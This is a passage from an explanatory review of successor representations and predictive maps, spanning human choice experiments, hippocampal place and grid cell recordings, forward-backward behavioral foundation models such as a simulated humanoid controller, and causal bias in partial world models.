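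More relearning trips could distinguish a slow planner from the map, as Musial and colleagues propose, because practice would improve the planner's choices but not the map's. The six-place town suggests another test that leaves the transitions unchanged. If the Park is worth 10 and the Market 6, a map based on coin tosses picks the wrong road, while a planner that knows the roads picks Left, however slowly it learned them. Rewards like these would show that a random-policy map still depends on a policy, although Musial and colleagues call it policy-independent.

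The results are harder to explain by a general lack of attention. Participants rarely switched in the control condition, so they were not choosing at random. The main results were similar when the researchers asked participants to estimate the reward each first choice would bring instead of making a choice.

The bar affected the results more than participants' drinking habits did. High-risk and low-risk drinkers showed similar gaps between their responses to reward changes and transition changes, but in both groups the gap was smaller in the bar. The odds ratio there was about 9, compared with 73 in the apartment. People in the bar adapted less to new rewards, and Musial and colleagues think they relied more on model-free values. Participants had learned the routes equally well in the two settings and made no more random switches in the bar, which makes lower motivation a less likely cause.

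### Boats that stay at their islands

Kahn and Daw found more direct evidence that people's maps depend on their own choices. Their 100 participants played a treasure game with two islands and two boats at each. In some trials, a participant sailed to an island and then picked a boat, which either held treasure or did not. These alternated with trials in which one of the four boats, chosen at random, visited the participant at home and showed whether it had treasure. The participant did not choose an island before a visit, so a model-free learner cannot use the visit to decide where to sail next.

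Suppose a visiting boat turns out to have treasure. A planner expects to pick the better boat at each island, so this discovery makes the boat's island more attractive mainly if the other boat there has recently had no treasure. A person with a policy-dependent map expects to repeat earlier choices, so the discovery matters mainly if they picked the same boat on their last trip to its island.

Kahn and Daw found both effects. In a statistical model of which island people chose next, the coefficient was 0.74 for the effect typical of planning and 0.38 for the effect typical of the map. Once the model included both, treasure had almost no effect of its own.

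Slow learning of transitions cannot explain the influence of earlier choices in this game, because the boats never change islands. A map based on coin tosses does not explain it either, because it would give the two boats at an island equal weight, whichever one the person had picked last. The researchers had also set the chances of treasure so that both islands were equally good for someone who picked boats at random. At the beginning, for example, the boats at one island gave treasure with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85, and those at the other with 0.325 and 0.675, so both pairs averaged 0.5.

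Selective attention remains possible, since people might remember the treasure better when it comes from a boat they recently picked. Kahn and Daw acknowledge more generally that a model they did not consider might explain the choices as well or better.

They also tested whether people rely less on the map when their habits mislead them. The chances of treasure changed 21 times during the game. In 15 of them, the better boat at each island stayed better, so old habits still pointed to the right island. In the other six, the better boat at each island became the worse one. After one such change from the starting values, a person's old favourites would yield treasure with probabilities of 0.325 at the first island and 0.15 at the second. A map based on those favourites would lead the person to the first island, even though the best boat, at 0.85, is now at the second.

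The map accounted for an estimated 60% of the combined weight of map and planning after changes that left the old habits useful, and 34% after changes that made them misleading. The estimates for 93 of the 100 participants shifted in this direction, although the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which can make people look more alike than they are. When Kahn and Daw applied the same analysis to a simulated player that ignored the type of change, they found no significant shift.

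The balance could change without the brain switching between two systems. Piray and Daw's default representation fit the choices equally well. It uses a single number to set the penalty for departing from habit. The estimated penalty fell after the misleading changes, bringing the choices closer to full planning.

Long-range predictions may also help people for whom planning is especially demanding. Children and adolescents often show weaker signs of planning than adults, perhaps because step-by-step simulation takes a lot of computation. In *Children leverage predictive representations for flexible, value-guided choice*, Zhang, Kahn and colleagues argue that children can use stored predictions to choose flexibly.

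Researchers do not yet know what prompts people to rely less on the map. After a misleading change in the treasure game, participants began to pick boats that their maps did not predict, and stood to lose treasure if they followed the old habits. Kahn and Daw suggest people could be responding to the failed predictions, to the losses, or to rewards that turn up where the map predicts few visits. They compared whole blocks of trials, so they could not distinguish between these signals.

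## Rats, place cells and mazes with moved barriers

A person's choices reveal their stored map only indirectly, but in rats and mice, researchers can record the brain cells that may hold such a map. The best-known candidates are the place cells of the hippocampus, a region that supports memory and navigation. Each place cell fires mainly when the animal is in one area, called the cell's *place field*. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* describes how O'Keefe and colleagues discovered these cells in rats on a platform. When a rat moved to a new spot, a new set of cells began to fire, and O'Keefe suggested that an observer could work out the rat's location from the cells' firing alone.

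In 2017, Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that place cells encode where an animal will go, rather than where it is. In their theory, each cell stands for one place s′, and when the animal is at s, the cell fires in proportion to M(s,s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′. The activity of all the cells at one moment then gives a row of the successor matrix M, and the activity of one cell across all locations gives a column.

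If the commuter's place cells worked this way, his Office cell would fire at strength 1 at the Office, 0.81 at Left, 0.66 at Home, and not at all at Right, which never leads to the Office. His Market cell would fire at only 0.08 at Home, but the Market cell of a driver who usually turned right would fire there at 0.73, so the two drivers would have different place fields in the same town.

### Tracks, barriers and goals

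Suppose a rat always runs from left to right along a straight track, one place per step, and γ is 0.9. The cell for place 20 fires at full strength there, at 0.9 of that strength in place 19, at 0.59 in place 15 and at 0.35 in place 10. It is silent from place 21 onwards because the rat never turns back. The field therefore stretches against the direction of travel. If the rat stepped left or right at random on a long track, the field would be symmetric, and firing would fall by about 37% per place on both sides.

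Mehta and colleagues recorded this stretching in 2000. As rats learned to run in one direction, symmetric fields became skewed backwards. *Functional Differences in the Backward Shifts of CA1 and CA3 Place Fields* adds that the backward shift depends on NMDA receptors, which help connections between neurons strengthen with experience. This suggests that learning causes the shift.

Later recordings make the shift weaker evidence for a map of habits. *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience* reports that about half the fields in CA1, the hippocampal area most of these experiments examine, moved significantly in a new environment, mostly backwards. But fields that moved on the first day tended to return towards their original positions on the second. If the shift were a lasting record of the animal's route, it should have persisted.

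There is a rival explanation for the backward shifts. In 2025, Madar, Jiang and colleagues compared simulated learning rules with place fields recorded in mice, in *Synaptic plasticity rules driving representational shifting in the hippocampus*. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, strengthening the connections between cells that fire together enlarged the simulated fields but did not move them. A different rule, in which one strong burst strengthens all inputs active within a few seconds of it, reproduced the backward shifts. It also reproduced some forward shifts, whereas a successor representation of a one-way run explains only backward ones.

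The theory's second prediction is that a place field should stop at a wall and bend around its end, because a rat rarely gets from one side to the other within a few steps, even though the two places may be only centimetres apart. In 2011, Alvernhe and colleagues put barriers in a maze, forcing rats to take detours, and found that fields near the barrier changed more than distant ones. The theory explains the difference by discounting, since a blocked path far ahead has little effect on the current prediction. However, a cell that responded to walking distance along the shortest route would also have a field that bends around walls, whatever the rat's habits.

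The third prediction is that activity will build up around places the animal often visits. In an experiment by Hollup and colleagues (2001), rats swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform where they could rest. The segment with the platform contained the most place fields, and the segment just before it came second. A successor representation produces this pattern for an animal that swims one way and lingers at the platform. It also predicts larger fields near the platform, but the recorded fields were about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that the theory is incomplete on this point.

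A new reward should affect the fields only gradually, as the animal changes its routes. But when Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) moved a hidden reward in a virtual environment, in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, the fields of a subgroup of CA1 cells in mice shifted to keep the same position relative to it. These cells seem to follow the reward rather than the expected visits to a fixed place. *Predictive Coding of Reward in the Hippocampus* describes a slower change, in which cells that had fired at the reward began over weeks to fire earlier, while the animal was choosing or approaching. That is a form of prediction, but an animal that learned only the value of each moment, with no table of future visits, could produce it too.

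### Grid cells and the choice of policy

Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many places arranged in a regular lattice. Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that these patterns correspond to eigenvectors of the successor matrix M. An eigenvector v assigns a number to each place so that multiplying by M only rescales the pattern (Mv = λv). A few eigenvectors can capture the main structure of a large matrix, and using them can smooth out errors while the animal is still learning.

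Since M = (I − γP)⁻¹, where P gives the one-step transition probabilities under the animal's policy, M has the same eigenvectors as P. Changing γ therefore changes only the eigenvalues of M, while changing the policy can also change its eigenvectors. For example, if a rat leaves room A for room B with probability a at each step and returns with probability b, the only eigenvector apart from a constant one is (a, −b). If the rat leaves each room on 10% of steps, this is (1, −1) after rescaling. If it dislikes room A and leaves it on 30% of steps, but still leaves room B on 10%, the eigenvector becomes (3, −1), although the rooms and the door are the same.

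Most of the evidence concerns the shape of the room. Krupic and colleagues found in 2015 that grids tend to line up with the walls of a square room, vary more in a circular one and differ between the two halves of a trapezoid. The simulated eigenvectors reproduced all three results, but the simulated animals wandered at random, so the match provides little evidence about the effect of habits. Some simulated patterns also had different spacing along the two sides of a rectangle, whereas recorded grids usually have similar spacing in all directions.

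Habitual travel may also affect grid cells. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* reports that grid fields in a new environment shifted backwards from run to run, and settled at landmarks when the animals learned successfully. In its model, slow changes in the connections from the hippocampus produce the shifts, and grid cells do not need to compute eigenvectors.

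### Rats and people in a maze that keeps changing

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested the theory through behaviour instead of recordings. Their maze was a raised floor, two metres on each side, made of 100 square tiles, with a hidden goal that never moved. Nine rats searched for chocolate milk, and 18 people searched for a gold star worth money in a virtual copy, where fog hid everything except the neighbouring tiles and a black wall that served as a landmark. Both groups trained on the complete floor, then had to go around gaps where the researchers had removed tiles. The researchers used 25 layouts for ten trials each, with a limit of 45 seconds per trial.

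Both species reached the goal on the first trial of many new layouts, and they took similar routes. The researchers compared these routes with those of three algorithms: a model-free agent, a successor agent, and a model-based agent that corrected its map of the tiles whenever it was next to a change.

They first took each algorithm along the paths the rats and people had followed and calculated how likely it was to make the same moves. The successor agent fit best on 60% of rat trials and 70% of human trials. The model-free agent fit worst overall.

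The researchers then let the algorithms choose their own routes. The model-based agent reached the goal most often, but overall the successor agent's paths were closest to those of the rats and people. People's paths were closer to the model-based agent's in the first five trials on a new layout and closer to the successor agent's in the last five, although by then a planner would have had a better map. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people save effort by relying on stored predictions once these work well enough. But the later starting points also required longer detours, so the shift could be due to harder routes as well as practice.

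These results are compatible with people's poor performance on revaluation tests after transitions change, because ten attempts at each layout gave a successor representation time to adjust.

The comparison is limited because the algorithms always had their exact location and had no replay between moves. They also did not model the possibility that rats stop to groom or choose a route because it feels safe. More importantly for the question of habits, the researchers did not include a successor representation for an animal that explores at random. Their results favour long-range predictions over the two alternatives, but do not show that those predictions must reflect the animal's own routes.

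### Locked doors and rerouted replay

Adding a barrier to a maze changes the connections between places, but also the maze's shape and the animal's movements. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*. Five rats moved between four identical boxes by pushing through swing doors, which the researchers could lock without changing the doors' appearance. A bell signalled which box would have food. In some sessions the researchers locked one door, and in others they let every door open in only one direction.

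Within the first quarter of a session, the rats learned to push less on locked doors than on open ones, but their place cells hardly responded to the locks. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells in the experiment with one locked door and 161 in the one-way experiment, and found no effect of the locks on the location, size or firing rate of the fields. Of 56 cells with a field near a fully locked door, only three changed in the way expected of a response to the lock. Most fields near the doors had not extended through them even when the doors were open.

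This is strong evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which locking a door should sharply reduce the predicted visits to the other side. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the theory may do better when animals repeat the same routes. To keep changes in movement from affecting the results, they mainly compared periods when the rats were searching for food inside a box. A rat stayed in the rewarded box for at least 30 seconds per trial, so at most moments it was unlikely to go through a door in the next second. If the cells predicted only about a second ahead, locking a door would change their predictions little except right beside it. But a cell that predicts such a short time ahead is hard to distinguish from one that simply marks location.

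Knowledge of the connections may lie in the order in which cells fire during replay. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) placed six see-through barriers in an arena with nine wells for chocolate milk. The barriers fit into 12 slots, allowing 924 layouts, and the layout and the main reward well changed before most sessions. They recorded up to 295 place cells at once in four rats, and analysed replay in the three with enough cells.

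When the rats paused, their place cells fired in rapid sequences, called replays, that traced paths through the arena. These paths went around the current barriers, even in rats that had experienced dozens of conflicting layouts. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the replays fitted the actual layout better than at least 95% of the other possible layouts. The replays often ended at the session's main reward well, and they matched the rat's next movements more closely than its previous ones.

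Meanwhile, most place fields remained stable. Widloski and Foster compared each cell's field between neighbouring sessions and found it stable in 58% of comparisons. The combined activity of all cells at each location was stable in 87% of comparisons. A minority of cells responded to the barriers, and these tended to recover their old fields when the researchers put a nearby barrier back. Widloski and Foster suggest that the connections between stable cells store the layout. The hippocampus would then combine a fixed set of locations with up-to-date knowledge of which ones connect, much as a one-step transition model does.

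Whether rats plan with this knowledge is uncertain. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, a review of such experiments, cautions that replay around barriers could simply reflect where the animal has recently been. Replay could also correct a stored map, as it does in the simulated agents that pass revaluation tests after enough replay.

In two further sets of recordings, place fields were not always stable. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* reports that some new place fields emerged at a recently locked door in a four-room maze, after the cells had fired there in replay. An average over hundreds of cells could hide a few such changes. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, a new detour strongly changed the place fields, and the animals' cells later replayed the detour even when it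 was no longer accessible. Unlike a locked door in the four-box experiment, a detour changes the path the animal runs during the recording, so it does not isolate the effect of the connections.

### Wall-hugging and the subiculum

*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of habits, and it found their influence mainly outside CA1. It studied the subiculum, the hippocampus's main output region, where some cells fire along walls and others in corners. Rats and mice tend to run beside walls and pause in corners, and one animal in a one-metre square spent about 86% of a trial in the outer half of the floor.

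Bennett and colleagues trained two successor representations on simulated place cells, one using the recorded path of a real animal and the other using a random walk with no preference for walls. They then divided each cell's firing map into nine parts, measured how similar the parts were to one another, and correlated the pattern of similarities with each model's. If the animal's movement habits affect place cell firing, the model trained on the recorded path should fit better.

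| Model | Fit to subiculum | Fit to CA1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated place cells alone | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Successor representation from a random walk | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Successor representation from a real path | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The model trained on real paths fitted significantly better than both alternatives in the subiculum, but did not differ significantly from either in CA1. Its advantage in the subiculum is modest, but the random-walk model already includes the shape of the room, so the additional fit comes from how the animals moved. In the real-path model, 36% of cells responded to walls, close to the 41% in the recordings.

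Bennett and colleagues explain the difference between the regions by how far ahead their cells predict. A discount factor γ applied every dt seconds gives a horizon of −dt/ln γ seconds. At about ten steps per second, the best value for CA1, 0.9, gives a horizon of roughly one second, and the best value for the subiculum, 0.995, gives about 20. A rat can reach only nearby places in one second, but in 20 it can run along a wall and stop in the next corner. However, the models in the table all used the longer horizon, so the comparison does not rule out short-range habits in CA1.

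The researchers also looked for fields that stretch against the animal's usual direction of travel along a wall. They found a significant effect in the subiculum (a correlation of −0.22 across 147 cells) but not in CA1 (−0.11 across 105 cells). These correlations are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The animals were also exploring freely, without a goal. Bennett and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the subiculum's predictions change when an animal has to adopt new routes.

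### Separating habits from space

Most barrier experiments change both the layout of the maze and the animal's habits. An experimenter has to change only the layout or only the habits to tell a successor representation of the animal's own policy from a map that records which places connect, regardless of how often the animal moves between them. The tests below would separate the two.

| Change | Map of the animal's habits | Map of connections |
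| --- | --- | --- |
| The rat learns to run the other way along the same track | Fields stretch in the opposite direction | No change |
| A new goal alters the rat's routes, but every door stays open | Fields change as the new routes become usual | No change |
| Researchers lock a door that the rat knows but never uses | No change | Fields near the door change |
| Researchers lock a door that the rat uses every day | Fields near the door change | Fields near the door change |

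A pure map of location would not change in any of these cases, and Duvelle and colleagues observed something close to that. A successor representation for a random explorer would behave like the map of connections in all four cases, so these tests could not distinguish it from that map.

Researchers would also have to control for movement, since place cells respond to running direction and speed. They could train two groups of rats on different routes through the same maze, then make both groups run the same short stretch at the same speed. If the cells hold a map of habits, the two groups should have different place fields on that stretch at first, and the difference should fade as the shared run becomes routine.

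## Successor models trained for many policies at once

A rat that had learned two sets of routes through one maze could in principle keep a separate map for each. Researchers have built learning programs that do something similar, so their predictions don't depend on a single policy. Some store a few maps and compare them, while others train one network to predict the results of a whole family of policies.

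### One map per policy

*Successor features* make it cheap to keep several maps. Barreto and colleagues describe each move from s to s′ by a list of numbers φ(s,a,s′), its features, and assume that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ·w. For a delivery driver, the features might be parcels delivered and tolls paid, and the weights w would be the price of each. The successor features of a policy are the feature totals it can expect, with a discount, after a given first action:

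ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The value of taking action a and then following π, written Q^π(s,a), is ψ^π(s,a)·w. If only three of the 10,000 places on a map ever have a reward, three features are enough, and each row of the table shrinks from 10,000 numbers to three.

When the rewards change, the program multiplies each stored ψ by the new weights to get the value of each old policy under the new rewards. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy, a step called *generalized policy improvement*.

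π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s,a)

Suppose that in the same six-place town, the Park is worth 10, the Market 5 and everything else 0, and the program has stored two policies. The man now always drives from Home to Left and on to the Office. A woman drives from Home to Right and on to the Market. On mornings when she starts from Left, where her sister lives, she goes to the Park instead.

| First move from Home | Value if the man's policy follows | Value if the woman's policy follows |
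| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0 (Office) | 9 (Park) |
| Right | 4.5 (Market) | 4.5 (Market) |

The highest entry is 9, so the program drives to Left and then to the Park. From Home, this combination is worth more than the man's routine, which is worth 0, or the woman's, which is worth 4.5, although neither driver ever goes from Home to the Park.

The result can't be worse than either policy because, as with a single policy, each policy's own action is among the options in every state. With estimated values, the shortfall is still at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

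Now suppose the woman also drives to the Office when she starts from Left. No stored policy then takes the road to the Park, so both entries for Left fall to 0 and the program goes to the Market instead. Its new policy would still take the road to the Park if it started from Left, so the program could add this policy to the collection and compare again. Barreto and colleagues point out that the new policy would then be at least as good as all the others everywhere, so the next round would be ordinary policy improvement. That requires a new map for the new policy, as it did with only one commuter.

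### A policy for every reward

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replace the short list of policies with a continuous family. Each policy has a label z, a vector of d numbers. One network, the forward representation F(s,a,z), summarises where policy z leads after action a in state s. Another, the backward representation B(s′), summarises how an agent can get to s′. Together they give the expected discounted visits to s′:

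M^π_z(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data recorded in s′. Policy z always takes the action with the largest F(s,a,z)·z.

To turn a new reward r into a label, the program averages reward times B over the recorded states:

z_r = Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′)

This works because the value of an action is the sum of future visits times rewards, which equals F(s,a,z)·z_r. When z = z_r, the policy already takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, so a round of policy improvement would not change it, and it is optimal. The program does no planning to find this policy, and its training data contained no rewards.

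An ordinary successor representation picks up the demonstrator's habits because its learning rule follows a recorded move to Left with whatever the commuter did next. Forward-backward training instead follows the same move with what policy z would do at Left, so a drive that ended at the Office can help train a policy that goes to the Park. With perfect training on data that cover every state and action, the commuter's preferences don't affect the learned model, just as they don't affect a one-step transition model.

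Gaps in the recordings remain a problem. In the town, the label for the new rewards is 10ρ(Park)B(Park) + 5ρ(Market)B(Market). If nobody in the recordings visited the Park, ρ(Park) is zero, and the program gets the label for a town where only the Market has a reward. Touati and Ollivier allow the user to enter a known target directly, as z = B(Park), but the network would have to extrapolate B(Park) from places it had seen. Their bound on the loss from imperfect training also requires F to be accurate for every starting state and action, including those nobody tried. They state that the method assumes a good exploration strategy.

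The averaging step also requires someone to supply a set of states with their rewards. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) remove this requirement in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their program searches for the rewards itself, using its own family of policies to explore.

A label of limited length loses information even when coverage is complete, because the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that if the label's length, d, is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Training is also circular because F and the policies depend on each other. In a toy problem with three states and three actions, training had not converged to the correct values after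 100,000 steps.

Their alternative learns future visits only for the policy that produced the data, and improves on that policy once. Over ten benchmark domains, it scored 24% higher on average than the original method. For a simulated four-legged robot the score rose from 246 to 645, while for a two-legged walker it fell slightly, from 400 to 379. With the commuter's recordings, however, this version would still drive to the Market, because reaching the Park takes more than one round of improvement. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The walking-robot data came from programs that explored widely, and improving once on a varied policy is likely to achieve more than improving once on a fixed routine.

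The training method affects how much thin coverage hurts performance. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) found that their simpler method still succeeded on low-coverage data where earlier methods did poorly. It learns features by predicting the internal encoding of the next state, with an added term that keeps the features from becoming too alike.

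### A humanoid trained to move like people

Sometimes the developer wants the model to inherit the demonstrators' habits. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, a controller for a simulated human body with 23 powered parts. It learned forward-backward representations while practising in the simulator for 30 million steps without task rewards. The researchers also gave it 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing housework. The recordings contain body positions but no actions.

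The recordings influence the controller through its labels. For each recorded motion, the program averages B over its states to get the label of a policy that should visit similar states. A separate network learns to distinguish the recorded states from those the controller visits under the same label. Training then rewards each policy for a high F·z, which makes it good at its task, and for visiting states that the separate network cannot distinguish from human ones.

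Tirinzoni and colleagues compared the controller with TD3, a standard learning algorithm that they trained from scratch on each task without human data. On 45 tasks defined by rewards, the controller averaged 151.7 points and TD3 averaged 249.7. The gap varied greatly with the type of movement.

| Movement | Number of tasks | Score relative to TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | 2 | 89% |
| Walking and running upright | 8 | 87% |
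| Sitting, lying and crouching | 6 | 71% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% |
| Rotating the body | 6 | 40% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% |

Fifty people watched pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced which. On the reward tasks, they found the controller more human-like in 83% of comparisons and TD3 more human-like in 4%. They judged the two about equally successful at those tasks, so many of the points the controller lost made little difference to viewers. On a second set of tasks, in which the body had to reach one of 50 poses, viewers preferred the controller's movements in 69% of comparisons and TD3's in 6%. The controller's worse performance was easier to see on these tasks, because it reached the pose in only 48% of attempts, against at least 95% for TD3.

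Inherited habits are most clearly useful when the reward is vague. For "run", the researchers rewarded the controller whenever its horizontal speed passed a threshold, in any direction. It ran forwards, probably because most people in the recordings do, while TD3 moved in a completely unnatural way. When rewarded for moving backwards at moderate speed, the controller did so, scoring 88% as much as TD3. For movements like these, the human habits are a default that an explicit reward can override. This stops working for some crawling movements. In one pair of tasks, the controller scored 90% as much as TD3 for holding a face-down crawling position, but 8% for crawling forwards in it.

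Imitation explains only part of the gap to TD3, since one controller had to handle every task without being trained for any of them. With the same human recordings, a larger network raised the score from 61% to 72% of TD3's. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a better way of calculating z improved performance on 42 of 45 reward tasks in the same simulated environment, without changing the learned policies. Some of the gap therefore came from translating rewards into labels.

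A general controller performed much better when trained with the recordings, which directed its practice towards movements worth learning. Forward-backward training alone, without human data, averaged 24.5 points on the reward tasks and reached none of the target poses. The body learned roughly how to get up but could not stay standing. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, because random noise added to the actions rarely uncovers new behaviour in a body with so many joints.

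Practice in the simulator also mattered. A forward-backward model did substantially worse when the researchers trained it only on the 30 million stored steps from the controller's own practice. A planner with a learned one-step transition model did worse still, scoring about 3% of what TD3 scored on standing and walking tasks. The same planner matched TD3 at walking when it used the simulator's true physics. The researchers think that, with the learned model, the planner tried actions unlike those in the data, where the model's errors accumulated, and that such a planner needs some penalty for unfamiliar actions.

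### What competence at many goals implies

A program that succeeds at many different goals must have learned a lot about its environment, whatever its training data. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, one can work out the environment's transition probabilities by querying such a program's policy.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities must not change over time. The agent sees the full state and does not act at random. Its goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability P of a transition is then at most

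√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. At the fork near the office worker's home, a left turn leads to the bridge with probability 0.95. Suppose an agent is asked to make 20 left turns and either reach the bridge at most k times or reach it more than k times, and must commit to one of these goals with its first action. At k = 18, a competent agent picks "more than 18", which has a probability of about 0.74. At k = 19, it picks "at most 19", which has a probability of about 0.64. The switch between k = 18 and k = 19 shows that the probability of a left turn leading to the bridge is close to 19 in 20.

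For this turn, an agent that performs perfectly on goals with up to 101 sub-goals must have learned the probability to within 0.031. If its success rate is only half the best possible, the margin grows to 0.044. Even agents that often fail at long goals must therefore have accurate knowledge of the transition. But they may not have learned the probabilities of rare events accurately. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound allows even the perfect agent an error of 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state need not have learned any transition probabilities.

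A narrow demonstrator does not meet the theorem's conditions. A program that copies the man's drive to the Office succeeds at one goal, and it would make the same choices whether the road to the Park was open or closed, so nobody could learn the state of that road from its policy. The theorem also implies that if the recordings leave a transition undetermined, training on them alone cannot guarantee success at the goals that depend on it. A developer who expects a model trained on a few routines to serve many new goals is assuming that it learned the transitions those routines left out.

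Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. However, the agents had learned from random actions, so their data were much more varied than a commuter's.

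*World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a version of the theorem that suits uneven agents better. It groups the goals whose best possible success rate depends on only one transition, and uses the agent's performance on that group to derive a guarantee for that transition. An agent that handles every goal involving the bridge must encode how often the left turn leads there, but this provides no guarantee about the ring road. The original theorem does not cover the humanoid's continuous movements, but the humanoid's scores suggest a similar unevenness, because they give much stronger evidence of competence at walking than at handstands.

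Even an accurate transition model may leave some causal questions unanswered. Suppose wet roads and slow traffic always appear together. An agent could reach all its goals by predicting them together, without knowing whether drying the road would speed up the traffic. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

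*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully see. It also shows that goals with only two sub-goals can be enough. But what the agent can observe limits what can be recovered from its policy. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policies may be identical whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be recovered from its choices.

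## Models that leave out what the demonstrator was reacting to

A program's choices reveal nothing about parts of the environment that it cannot observe. The problem is different when the demonstrator could observe something that the model cannot, as with the driver who followed a traffic report that her phone did not record. Sometimes the recordings contain the missing information, but the developer leaves it out of the model to save computation. Predicting every camera image during a plan is slow, and most of the detail doesn't affect the decision. Many planners therefore use a *partial model*, which may predict a later reward from the starting state and a list of actions, without predicting the observations in between. Rezende and colleagues show that this shortcut can make the predictions depend on the demonstrator's policy.

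### Hugging bears

In their example, FuzzyBear, a walker in a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal chance, sees which it is, and then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly, and 0 for running. The best policy in the forest is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Suppose the demonstrator hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies. In 100 walks, that makes 45 hugs of teddies and 5 of grizzlies. A partial model receives only the actions "forest, hug", so it learns the average reward over these 50 walks:

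0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

A walker who hugs whatever turns up will hug as many grizzlies as teddies, and earns much less:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

In general, let p(b) be the chance of meeting bear b, π(hug|b) the demonstrator's chance of hugging it, and r(b) the reward for doing so. The partial model learns the observational average:

E[r | forest, hug] = Σ_b [ p(b) π(hug|b) / Σ_b′ p(b′) π(hug|b′) ] r(b)

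The planner needs the interventional average:

E[r | do(forest), do(hug)] = Σ_b p(b) r(b)

The fraction in the first formula is the probability that the bear was b, given that the demonstrator hugged it. It depends on the demonstrator's policy, which does not appear in the second formula.

Suppose the walker can also stay home for a reward of 0.6. The planner chooses the forest, because it values the forest at 0.85. If the walker then hugs the first bear it meets, it earns 0.25 on average. If it looks at the bear and then acts perfectly, it earns 0.5, still less than it would have earned at home.

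The error grows with the demonstrator's skill. If the demonstrator handles each kind of bear correctly with probability q, the model predicts 1.5q − 0.5 for "forest, hug". The prediction is 0.25, which is correct, when the demonstrator chooses by coin toss (q = 0.5). It rises to 1 when the demonstrator is perfect (q = 1), which is twice what anyone can earn in the forest. The planner starts leaving home once q exceeds about 73%.

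A one-step model avoids the problem by predicting the bear first and then the reward for hugging that bear. In a camera-based system, however, it has to generate the images that the partial model was supposed to skip. Data from a demonstrator who ignores the bear would also remove the bias, but Rezende and colleagues point out that this demonstrator would need an enormous amount of practice to reach interesting situations in a complex environment.

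Even with the interventional average, the planner can choose badly. The average is 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running, so if staying home were worth 0.4, the planner would stay home and miss the 0.5 available in the forest. This happens because the average applies to a list of actions fixed in advance, while the best plan is a rule that chooses actions based on the bear.

### Recording the intended action

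Rezende and colleagues correct the model by giving it a variable z that lies between the demonstrator's state and the action. Everything the demonstrator saw must influence the action only through z. Causal theory calls such a variable a *backdoor* variable, and it allows the effect of an action a on an outcome y to be calculated from recordings:

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | z, a)

The formula works only if the recordings contain every action under consideration together with every value of z.

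One simple choice for z is the intended action. Learning programs often pick an action based on what they observe and then occasionally replace it with a random one, in order to explore. If the log keeps both the intended and the executed action, the model can learn how often each intention occurs and what follows each combination. Take the figures of 90% and 10% as the demonstrator's intentions:

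| Intended action | Share of encounters | Chance of a teddy | Average reward for hugging | Reward for running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hug | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |

The −0.35 comes from the few occasions when the demonstrator meant to run but exploration produced a hug. Averaging over both intentions gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, the correct value of hugging every bear.

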